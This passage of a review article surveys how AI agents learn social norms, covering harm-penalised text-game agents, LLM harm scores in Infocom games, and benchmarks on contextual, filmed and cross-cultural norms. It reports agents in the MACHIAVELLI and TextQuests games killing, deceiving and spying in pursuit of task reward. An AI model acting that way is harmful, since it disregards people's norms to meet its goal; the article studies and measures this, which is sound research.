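Ammanabrolu and colleagues also built GALAD, an agent that uses a prior at an earlier stage, to make harmful commands less likely to be generated rather than to penalize them. Their prior was Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Delphi was too large to run at every move, so they used it to train a model about a hundredth of its size to suggest commands.

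The small model learned from records of other games, none of which were among the 25 in the test. For each recorded command, Delphi estimated the probability that it was bad in its context. The training loss was

loss = λ · (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · L(a | c)

L is the usual loss for predicting the recorded command, and λ is a scaling constant. A command that Delphi rated 90% likely to be bad had a tenth of the weight of one it rated certainly acceptable, so the small model seldom learned to suggest it. A second network then learned to choose among the suggestions using the task reward alone. Unlike the penalties that Baum and colleagues criticize, GALAD's training directly changes the options the agent chooses from, making harmful ones rarer but not eliminating them.

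Ammanabrolu and colleagues scored harm without the severity levels, so the figures below are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, no prior | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| RoBERTa ban | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| RoBERTa ban, with GALAD's extra game records | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with perfect labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

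GALAD caused 15% less harm than the RoBERTa ban. The 25% reduction in harmful behaviour that the paper reports is for harm relative to progress through the game. GALAD also caused 42% less harm than an agent whose command model learned from the same game records, and this comparison is probably the better measure of what its approach added.

Adding those records to the RoBERTa agent raised its harm from 1.48 to 2.16. The games and the prior were unchanged, but the agent now chose from different commands, and the prior evidently missed more of the harmful ones. Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute the increase to a bias towards harmful actions in the new records. A prior that works with one agent may therefore work much less well with another in the same environment, just because the second agent considers different commands.

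GALAD had a stronger prior that also took the context as input, but it still caused almost three times as much harm as it did with perfect labels. Also using a smaller version of the prior to penalize the reward raised harm to 1.53 and lowered completion to 2.45%.

### Labels from other games in the same collection

A norm model can also learn from games that resemble the one where the agent will act. Mujtaba and colleagues used their MACHIAVELLI classifiers in this way, to steer agents in ten games that had supplied none of the training labels. This is less demanding than transfer from a comic strip, since the games are all interactive stories with the same labelling scheme. The agent's final policy was a weighted average:

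π(a) = (1 − α) · P_task(a) + α · P_ethics(a)

P_task comes from an agent trained on that game's task reward, P_ethics comes from the classifiers, and α sets the balance between them. The classifiers steered each agent away from one type of wrong at a time. In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 100 for each type of wrong. The killing and deception columns each show agents steered away from the wrong named in that column, and the column for all violations averages over agents with different targets.

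| Agent | Game points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Task reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Classifiers, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Classifiers, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Llama 2 with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 |
| Perfect labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

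With full weight on the classifiers, the agent killed less than a third as often as it did under the task reward alone. But it no longer pursued the task, and it earned no more points than a random agent.

At α = 0.5, Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers reduced violations to 100 and kept about half of the original points. The artificial conscience, an older method that penalizes harmful actions while the agent trains, reduced violations to 106 and kept 93% of the points. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the artificial conscience. This is true of the number of violations, but the older method balances conduct and task performance better. The advantage of the classifiers is that engineers can adjust them without retraining the agent.

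Agents that avoided killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because many scenes offer a choice between a serious wrong and a milder one. A norm objective that covers only some norms can therefore increase violations of the rest, even when it correctly identifies violations of the norms it covers.

### Language models that play the games themselves

In recent experiments, the agent is often a large language model, which has learned about norms and games from the same broad training. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 such models on the 25 Infocom games. The instructions were to finish the game and did not mention morality. The models could return to any earlier point in the game, and no separate norm model restrained them.

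The table shows how far five of the models got without hints, and how much harm they had caused after 500 and 800 steps.

| Model | Progress, 500 steps | Harm, 500 steps | Progress, 800 steps | Harm, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 17.2 | 41.2% | 26.2 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 18.7 | 35.7% | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 16.0 | 27.4% | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 15.9 | 25.4% | 39.8 |
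| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 12.0 | 21.1% | 17.6 |

These harm scores aren't comparable to CALM's much lower 3.13, because harm adds up over a run and these runs were at least five times as long. The models also got much further than CALM did, and some wrongdoing is part of the plot. In the 2021 study, expert routes through whole games had an average immorality score of 22.8.

Comparisons between models that made similar progress are more informative. Grok 4 and o3 both completed about 31% of the checkpoints, but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini both completed between 22% and 23%, but GPT-4.1's harm score was 11.4 and Grok 3 mini's was 17.8. Broad training evidently doesn't give every model the same standard of conduct, at least in games.

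In the longer runs, most of the models in the table made little progress between steps 500 and 800 but kept causing harm at roughly the same rate as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate more than doubled, from about 3 points per hundred steps to 8. A short test, or one that ends when the agent stops making progress, would miss this later harm.

The implications for conduct outside games are less clear. A model told only to win may reasonably treat killing a troll as part of the story, and the harm score does not distinguish this from poor judgement. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

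Both collections of games are now also used as general safety tests. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a dashboard that measures risk partly with MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at the time, but that average also covered things like overconfidence and resistance to jailbreaks, so it can't show how well the model follows norms in an unfamiliar game.

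### Broad text or local demonstrations

A few dozen local demonstrations might make a prior learned from broad text unnecessary. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing such a prior with a norm model learned from local demonstrations, using the same agent in the same game.

Frazier and colleagues retrained BERT on labelled sentences from *Plotto*, which raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 83.8%. But every retrained classifier had already learned from the comic strip, and there was no classifier trained on *Plotto* alone for comparison. The results therefore cannot show whether the comic still helped once *Plotto* labels were available.

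MACHIAVELLI provides another partial comparison, in which classifiers trained on similar games reduced killing and deception more than Llama 2 did with an ethical instruction. However, Llama 2 was playing the game as well as judging it, and it earned hardly more points than a random agent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the norms came from. The classifiers also learned from labels rather than demonstrations. The experiments with perfect labels cannot stand in for learning from demonstrations either, because they give the agent a correct verdict on every action, which no realistic set of demonstrations could do.

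A direct test would train the same agent separately with each of three norm models: one learned from broad text, one from local demonstrations, and one from both. Varying the number of demonstrations would show how many the prior can replace, and a final test in a new game would show which norm model transfers best. The combined model would probably do best, because the two sources have different gaps. Considerate people's demonstrations rarely cover murder, which general text often discusses, while general text can't supply a norm that one community has made up for itself.

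The existing games mostly test norms that favour broad priors. Their labels cover killing, stealing, lying and similar wrongs, which nearly every community condemns and many texts describe. A prior could do well on all of them and still fail to predict local norms, such as when a newcomer to the care home may change the television channel.

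## Judgement benchmarks: how norms change with place, role and occasion

Most everyday norms apply in fewer situations than the norms against killing and stealing that the text games tested. Whether an act is acceptable under these norms depends on the circumstances, such as whether the person rolling up a stranger's sleeve is a nurse or a bus passenger, or whether someone is eating at a dinner party or a court hearing. Several benchmarks, or sets of test questions, vary the circumstances and compare models' verdicts with people's.

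### What a verdict depends on

Bertram Malle and colleagues, in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, make context part of a norm's definition. They asked people which norms apply in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the prescriptions named were specific to the context. They suggest representing a norm as D(A, C), a value for action A in context C that runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). The context includes the place, the time, the type of event, the agent's own role, and who else is present and in what role.

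A context could activate norms in two ways. An agent might first work out what kind of situation it is in, then apply the norms for that situation. Or each feature might activate its own norm, so that a speech activates the norm of keeping quiet and someone else's phone activates the norm of leaving it alone. The second method needs no overall judgement, but it relies on features occurring in their usual combinations. During a memorial service in a care home's common room, the chairs, the television and the snack table would all activate the norms of an ordinary afternoon, so the agent could behave badly even if it had learned each norm correctly.

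For norms about information, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a more exact list. It treats privacy as a matter of whether information moves in the way its context requires, and describes each transfer by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information and the terms of the transfer. Suppose a night nurse tells the care home's doctor, in confidence and to help with treatment, that a resident has fallen. Hardly anyone would object. If the nurse tells the resident's neighbour instead, the sender, subject, information and terms are the same, but the act is now a breach of confidence. Changing any of the other elements can also reverse the verdict:

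| Element | Acceptable | Objectionable |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The night nurse | A priest who heard about the fall in confession |
| Recipient | The home's doctor | The resident's neighbour |
| Subject | The resident | Another nurse, who fell at home |
| Type of information | The fall | A change to the resident's will |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | In return for a payment |

A norm model whose only input is "reports a fall" must give the doctor and the neighbour the same score. More training data cannot correct this. If an act is acceptable in 70% of the contexts where it occurs, a model without access to the context can be right at most 70% of the time. The norm prior that restrained agents in the Infocom games had this limitation because its only input was the command.

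A model given the context can still miss a relevant change, such as the switch from doctor to neighbour, or react to an irrelevant one, such as the nurse saying "had a tumble" instead of "fell". Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors. If a benchmark consists of pairs in which the same act is proper once and improper once, a model that ignores context scores 50% on single items but never gets both halves of a pair right. *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark of images from different cultures, found a similar pattern, with fairly good scores on single images and very low ones on groups. A benchmark also needs pairs that differ only in wording or another irrelevant detail, to detect models that react to such changes.

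### Verdicts on described situations

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collected 155,000 norms across 129 settings such as buses, lifts and amusement parks. It gave annotators a setting and a behaviour, and asked for circumstances that would make the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected, whereas earlier collections usually started from a story and asked what was appropriate in it. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a working barista. Circumstances can also interact. A waiter can typically drink soda, and people can typically drink soda while working, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while working. A model therefore can't reach the right verdict by approving each circumstance separately.

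The researchers trained three language models to choose among the labels and tested them on combinations of setting and behaviour absent from training. The best, RoBERTa, was right 75.4% of the time. This tests transfer to new combinations rather than to new places, since the café could appear in training with other behaviours.

There is no directly comparable human score. When Ziems and colleagues asked other people to check a sample of the annotators' work, a majority of raters judged only 55% of the situations fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in experience, such as whether an annotator knew a country's holiday customs. Situations written by a version of GPT-3 scored slightly higher, at 61.1%, and the researchers found that its answers tended to be more conventional. People may agree more readily about ordinary circumstances than about the unusual ones NormBank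 was designed to collect. If so, the labels are least reliable for the unusual cases, which are the most informative ones for a test of context.

Delphi, the model that guided the GALAD agent, also judges situations that people describe to it. Its creators, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), published *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* several years after its public release. Discover covered Delphi at the time of its release under the headline *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Some of Delphi's answers depended on context. It rated ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, including "during workdays", but changed its verdict when the person was in a meeting.

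Other answers contained both kinds of error. Discover quotes the creators' concern that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, which suggests that Delphi sometimes treated it as an excuse. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending either $15,000 or $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay, and objected to the waste only at $15 billion. People picked out these examples, so they can't show how common either error was.

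Ziems and colleagues also point out that Delphi rated yelling and clenching fists as inappropriate, though both are normal on a roller coaster. This is weaker evidence of a fault in the model, because a person told only that someone is yelling would probably imagine an ordinary setting too. The example mainly shows why an agent should pass the setting to its norm model along with the action. Wording can still change the result when the circumstances stay the same, as it did with the comic-strip classifier in Superhero World.

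### Moral language from one topic to another

A change of topic can also cause a model to make errors, because people express the same value differently across topics. Safety means seat belts and speed limits in discussions of driving, but masks and distance in discussions of COVID-19. *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on 35,108 tweets about seven topics, including the 2016 US presidential election, the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had marked each tweet for ten values and vices, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal, or as having no moral content.

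The researchers trained BERT on some topics and tested it on others. The scores below are micro-F1, averaged over the seven topics. Micro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of correct labels that a model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct.

| Training data | Test data | Score | Always answering "nonmoral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same topic | One topic | 73.1 | 46.0 |
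| Six other topics | One topic | 64.8 | 46.0 |
| Six other topics, then the same topic | One topic | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| One topic | The six others | 53.3 | 45.9 |

On average, a model trained on six topics kept about two-thirds of its advantage over the constant answer when tested on a seventh, while a model trained on a single topic did only slightly better than the constant answer on other topics. Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter a great deal, as it did for rewards learned from demonstrations. But on tweets about the Baltimore protests and on a collection of offensive language, the model trained on the other six topics scored below the constant answer. Most tweets in both sets had no moral content, so a model trained on more moral language would have mislabelled some of them as moral.

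A small amount of data from the new topic recovered most of the loss. After training on the six other topics, BERT needed only 10% of the new topic's tweets to match a model trained on 90% of them without the other topics. However, training on the full set for the new topic lowered the average score on the original six from 73.4 to 66.2. A care robot that adapts to its second home in this way might become less reliable in the first.

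Later studies have moved beyond these topics. Liscio and colleagues (2023) developed a way to compare what a classifier has learned about each moral concept in different topics. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) tested a classifier on other kinds of text, including short vignettes and arguments from debate sites. The results were good enough that its creators recommended using it on new material without retraining. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, found that moving from Twitter to Reddit lowered micro-F1 by 14.9%, while the reverse move lowered it by only 1.5%. Classifiers detected loyalty most consistently between the two sites and authority least consistently.

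These classifiers all identify which value a text appeals to, not whether an act is right. A model could recognize every mention of authority and still be wrong about when a nurse may overrule a resident. The drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar topics is still relevant to norm models that learn from text, since they have to recognize moral considerations before they can weigh them.

### Verdicts on filmed situations

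*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses videos recorded by people wearing cameras, so a model has to find the relevant facts itself, whereas a written description has already picked them out. The benchmark has 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos. For each question, the model chooses the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification for it. The options often reflect conflicting norms. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the best answer is to get to dry ground first, rather than step straight in or move away.

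People got both the action and the justification right 92.4% of the time. The best model in the original study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, compared with 25.3% for always choosing the same option. After examining models' reasoning on 100 questions, the researchers attributed more than 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms, such as prioritizing the wrong norm, and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

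Newer models do better, but probably still not as well as people. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 543 EgoNormia questions in which another person was visible. It chose the right action 66.9% of the time. This score doesn't require a correct justification. The selected questions may also have been easier, since GPT-4o scored 56.7% on them but only 45.1% for actions in the original study.

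Jung and colleagues then kept the right action the same but replaced one of the wrong options, "none of the above", with something that another person in the video was doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 32.4%, and it chose the new option more than half the time. When the replacement came from an unrelated video, accuracy fell only to 62.6%, so an extra option by itself made little difference.

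This error is especially serious for norms that depend on role. In Jung and colleagues' own benchmark of 1,000 questions, one picture shows a baseball game from behind home plate. The correct answer is the umpire's action, and the wrong answers include swinging the bat. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, scored 66.1%, while a person who answered 200 of the questions scored 94.5%. The model scored 94.3% on questions where the right response was to watch or wait, but only 50.9% where it had to act. A care robot with the same weakness might see a nurse helping a resident undress and conclude that it should help too.

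Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, had people review EgoNormia's reference answers. The reviewers frequently disagreed with them, often because the chosen action neglected immediate safety or coordination with others. For a video of someone mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer was to rake up the clippings, but NoRA's annotators thought the person should finish the current strip. This disagreement can be consistent with the human score of 92.4%, because the best of five options may not be what a sensible person would do.

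In NoRA, models therefore have to propose actions themselves and support them with visible facts and reasons. The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2, scored 0.385 out of 1 for overall agreement with the human annotations. But agreement is a doubtful standard when several actions are reasonable. Three people who each proposed one action for 30 of the videos scored only 0.257 for how closely their actions matched the reference ones. On the same measure, models asked simply what they would do next scored between 0.28 and 0.39. The comparison was not controlled and does not show that the models choose more appropriate actions than people do. A good answer can score low on an open-ended test simply because the annotators did not think of it.

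### Acting on a norm that nobody mentions

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. Models can do very well on such questions. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o reasoned correctly about five norms in 98.75% of cases described in text and 92.5% of those shown in images. But the question reveals that a norm is at stake, a hint that an agent doesn't get while working on a task.

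*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without the hint, using 550 simulated scenes in which an agent could reach an ordinary goal either politely or rudely. For example, an agent told to collect a toy from a pickup point might find people queuing there. The agent planned what to do from a picture of the scene and a list of possible actions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but kept the norm in only 24.7%. The study has no human score, though the researchers checked that every scene had a solution that satisfied both requirements.

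When the instructions stated the rule, compliance rose to 63.8%. For staying out of someone else's bedroom, it rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. The models could therefore often follow a norm that they had not applied by themselves. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of help to find out what was missing:

| Help given | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
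| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A reminder of the type of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint from a small model trained to spot norms | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

General norms hardly helped, while a description of the scene helped almost as much as the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that identifying the relevant evidence is harder than knowing the norms. This is plausible, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because they did not check whether the retrieved norms were relevant and some of the descriptions were close to instructions. The bedroom description, for example, told the agent to consider whether it should enter.

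The result also seems to conflict with EgoNormia, where most errors involved norms rather than perception. Both findings can hold if models see the objects in a scene but fail to recognize which ones matter. A model that notices an open bedroom door and walks in has perceived the door correctly. EgoNormia would probably count this as an error about norms, but a sentence drawing attention to the door could still prevent it.

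Some of NormAct's norms are also debatable. In one task, an agent is told that it is hungry and wants to eat the bread on the table, and it fails unless it washes the dish afterwards. None of the models washed the dish without help, but many people would leave it until later.

These low scores apply most directly to agents that have to remember the norm themselves. A separate norm objective scores every action during training, so it doesn't need a prompt to check whether a norm applies. It still has to pick out the open door from everything else in view. Balancing the norm against the task is also difficult. In NormAct, failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5% when the instructions stated the rule, but failures to balance the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

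A high score on any of these benchmarks could also come from familiarity with the situations it describes. Ziems and colleagues used GPT-3 to list roles and behaviours for NormBank, and Rezaei and colleagues used a model to write EgoNormia's answer options, so both contain situations that are already plausible to language models. Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the video. This prevents guessing from the options alone, but a model may still have been trained on thousands of accounts of how people behave in kitchens and shops. Li and colleagues gave NormGym arbitrary norms so that an agent cannot recall the answer and has to learn it from the people around it.

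## Studies across cultures: norms learned from one population and applied to another

Real communities also differ in their norms. Several studies compare populations directly, either by training a separate model on each or by testing how well one model predicts the judgements of many.

### Altruism in two groups of players

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 US adults for *Culturally-attuned AI*, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*. The player had 60 seconds to make onion soups, while a second cook had to walk much further for onions and called for help. The player could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soups. Participants did not know that the second cook was a program.

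In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but less than half the standard deviation within either group, and group membership explained only about 4% of the variation between individuals. In the second round, the players moved to the harder side, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first. One minute of help therefore changed behaviour by about as much as the first-round difference between the groups, which was no longer significant by the third round.

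The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a separate reward to each group's first-round play. They scaled the rewards so that having onions in one's own pot was worth 1. The other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. These weights differ more than threefold, although how often the groups shared differed less than twofold. The two ratios need not match, because a weight doesn't measure how often people share, but the difference in weights is not evidence that one group cares three times as much about the other cook.

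The gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may partly reflect the gender mix of the two groups. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. The Latino group still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, but the algorithm learned from play data that weren't adjusted for gender.

Oliveira and colleagues then applied both rewards to six new kitchen layouts without further training. In every layout, the reward learned from Latino participants gave sharing more weight, relative to cooking, than the other reward did. In a more demanding test, the agent had to decide at each step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers matched the features by hand, so "onions in pot" became "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". Over 100 runs, the agent with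 the Latino group's weights donated more often.

This result follows almost directly from the weights. If the other agent has no money, a gift earns the giver 0.27 points with the Latino group's weights, or 0.08 with the White group's. If the giver later runs out because it gave that unit away, it loses about 2 points, since it misses the 1 point for having money and takes a 1-point penalty for having none. Giving therefore raises the giver's expected score roughly when the chance of this happening is below 13.5% with the Latino group's weights, or below 4% with the White group's.

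The test shows that a learned weight can guide behaviour in a new task once somebody has decided which features correspond. No people played the donation game, so the test can't show whether the two groups would differ in the same way with money. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this. As a reason for doubt, they cite earlier research in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

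### Etiquette with and without the local rule

Language models' training data may already cover the customs of many countries. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can judge behaviour by such customs, using 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. GPT-4 wrote the stories from rules in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. In one story, a dinner guest empties his plate, although in Egypt leaving a little food shows appreciation. The model must judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The prompt includes either the rule itself, the country plus an abstract value such as respect for the host, or only the country.

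GPT-4 scored 87.6% when given the rule, and people scored 95.6%. The best models of 2024 scored between 51% and 56% when given only the country, a condition in which nobody measured human performance. Students from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6% when given both the country and the value, but they judged only 12 stories per country, all about their own country.

Newer models seem at first to have made little progress. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on corrected stories. They also ran a simpler test, using only the stories to which the norm applied, in which the model had to choose between acceptable and unacceptable. The last two columns give the average of its accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable stories, calculated from their results.

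| Model | All stories, with rule | All stories, country only | Norm applies, with rule | Norm applies, country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 65.3% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 55.9% | 98% | 78% |
| Ministral 3B | 65.9% | 43.5% | 79% | 55% |

The difference comes from the "neither" stories, which make up 30.5% of the test. Rao and colleagues created these by pairing a story with a rule from a different part of the world, so "neither" means that the rule is irrelevant. A model given only the country, and not the rule, has no way to identify these stories. If it got them all wrong and every other story right, it would score 69.5%. Gemini got them all wrong and scored 65.3%, so most of its errors came from a fault in the question rather than ignorance of the norms. GPT-5.6's fall from 98% to 78% is a real loss.

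Some evidence also suggests that models perform unevenly across countries. The best models of 2024 did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on stories from African-Islamic countries. *Cultural Compass* (2026) applied the same norms to the replies of three models from 2024 and 2025, and found fewer violations for countries such as the USA and Sweden than for China or South Korea.

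### How far societies differ

A model can score well on etiquette stories without knowing much about how countries differ, since thanking a host is polite almost everywhere. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) measured that knowledge directly. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the same 150 scenarios, such as laughing or reading a newspaper in various situations. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated each society's average rating of each scenario on a six-point scale.

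The models' estimates varied between societies by less than half as much as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimates and ratings across societies was 0.23 to 0.33. Together, these figures imply that if one society rates a behaviour one point more acceptable than another, the models' estimates differ by only about 0.10 to 0.16 points on average. A norm reward built from such estimates would be almost the same for both societies.

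Accuracy was much higher for kissing and flirting than for ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about differences that involve vulgarity. Prompting in local languages helped only modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy, so the makeup of the sample probably doesn't explain the result.

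### Learning the norms during the visit

A model with poor knowledge of a community might still learn its norms by dealing with people there. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested six small language models in simulated conversations set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. The small model had a goal, such as securing a freight contract. A larger model played the other person, who would agree only if the small model followed the local norms. The larger model was forbidden to explain those norms. After each conversation, it scored the exchange 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for any violation.

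The most successful learners had a memory. After each conversation, they reviewed the transcript and the change in their score, then wrote down the norms that might explain the change. They retrieved these notes in similar situations. Memory significantly improved the scores of all six models, and raised the average score of the best learner, Gemma4-E4B, from 0.13 to 0.34. In new scenarios from the same cultures, the notes raised Gemma4-E4B's score by 0.12 and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06. The researchers did not test notes from one culture in another.

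Some of these gains could come from the notes reminding a model of customs in its training data. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran a small trial in which they rewrote 15 real norms to make them unfamiliar and removed all references to real cultures. For example, "Pay respect to seniors in all situations" became a norm about respecting children. Memory raised Gemma4-E4B's average score from −0.422 to −0.033, equivalent to about six of the 15 scenarios improving by one step. The score also tended to rise from one episode to the next, but this trend was not significant (p = 0.14).

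The trial is encouraging because the model could not have recalled these norms, but 15 scenarios are too few to show steady learning. The final score was near zero, which means violations were still about as common as full compliance. Real visitors rarely get a numerical score after every conversation, though they may see sanctions that provide similar information.

### Crossing a road in Germany and Japan

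Cultural differences also affect how people move. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 60 people in each country who crossed the same street in virtual reality. Cars approached at 30 km/h, and where there was no zebra crossing, participants had to choose a gap between them. The researchers trained models to predict people's choices in one country and tested them in the other. These models predict behaviour rather than judge it, but a norm reward could be trained on the same recordings.

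The participants in Japan waited a median of 12.7 seconds, compared with 9.5 in Germany, and generally accepted slightly larger gaps. They also followed bad examples less. When virtual pedestrians crossed in a risky gap of 4 seconds, the median accepted gap fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds in Germany but stayed at 6.5 in Japan.

Neural networks transferred between the countries better than the other kinds of model, and relied on the same three main features in both. However, average error is a weak test of whether a norm has transferred. Even in the country where they were trained, the models' predictions were off by about 1.05 seconds on average, because individuals vary so much. The typical difference between countries was only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. If the errors follow a normal distribution, predicting that everyone in a country steps out 0.3 seconds too soon would increase the average error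 by only about 0.03 seconds.

Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, collected recordings of robots and pedestrians at eight sites in five countries. They note that people prefer to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and on the left in Singapore and Japan. A robot that always keeps right would therefore go against the local preference in Singapore and Japan.

Models trained on older recordings did worse on the new ones, but culture may not be the reason. At the end of its predicted path, one navigation model, ViNT, had an average error of 0.46 metres on a dataset it had trained on, 0.85 metres on the new recordings, and 0.83 metres on an older dataset it had not trained on. Most of the increase in error may come from unfamiliar places, crowds and robots.

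### Three reasons for failure

When a model learned in one population fails in another, the two populations may hold different norms. They may also share a norm but follow it in different ways. For example, the residents of two care homes may all object to anyone blocking the television. Staff in one home walk behind the chairs. In the other home the chairs stand against the wall, so staff crouch and hurry past the screen. A reward that favours walking behind chairs fails in the second home, although the norm is the same. The failure may also come from uneven training data, such as hundreds of recordings from one home and only five from the other.

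Each cause requires a different remedy. If the norms differ, the model has to evaluate the same conduct differently for each population. If people follow a shared norm differently, the model needs better features, such as how long the view is blocked. More recordings are enough only if the problem is too little data.

The road-crossing study largely rules out a lack of data as an explanation, because it recorded 3,547 usable trials in Germany and 3,398 in Japan on the same virtual street. It can't distinguish between the other explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants in Japan chose larger gaps in traffic either to avoid risk or out of consideration for drivers. Participants in Germany might value consideration just as much but think a smaller gap is considerate enough.

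Eriksson and colleagues provide the best evidence that norms themselves differ between societies, because people in each society rated the same behaviour in the same situations. Their ratings make it possible to distinguish real disagreement between societies from a model's mistakes about it. The study does not show whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to elicit it, and it includes no behavioural data that could reveal different ways of following a shared norm. Oliveira and colleagues recorded behaviour but did not ask participants what they considered acceptable, so their results can't show whether the groups held different norms.

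A study could separate the three explanations by recording equal amounts of behaviour from both populations in the same situations and asking participants which conduct is acceptable. If both conduct and judgements differ, the norms probably differ. If only conduct differs, people are probably following a shared norm in different ways. If neither differs and the model still fails, the problem is in its data or learning method. Nobody seems to have done this with a learned norm objective.

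### One model per community or one for all

The best argument for separate models is that some norms can't be averaged. A robot that learns from people who keep left and people who keep right, without knowing which is which, may end up walking down the middle. A separate model for each population avoids this, and its owners can inspect it for the community it serves. But each model needs enough local data, and Oliveira and colleagues warn that it may also learn local prejudices.

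A single model that takes the community as an input can learn what communities have in common from their combined data. This shared training can reduce the amount of local data needed, as it did for classifiers of moral language in tweets. But the model also has to adjust its output enough for each community. In the survey comparison, naming a society changed the models' estimates far too little. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States.

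Both designs also require someone to decide what counts as a community, and a country is often a poor choice. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only each country's dominant customs and leaves out differences between regions and social classes. They suggest letting users specify their own norms or opt out of adaptation. The *Overcooked* players all lived in one country, and even dividing them into two groups explained little of their behaviour, so an agent that assigned each player the group average would misjudge most of them.

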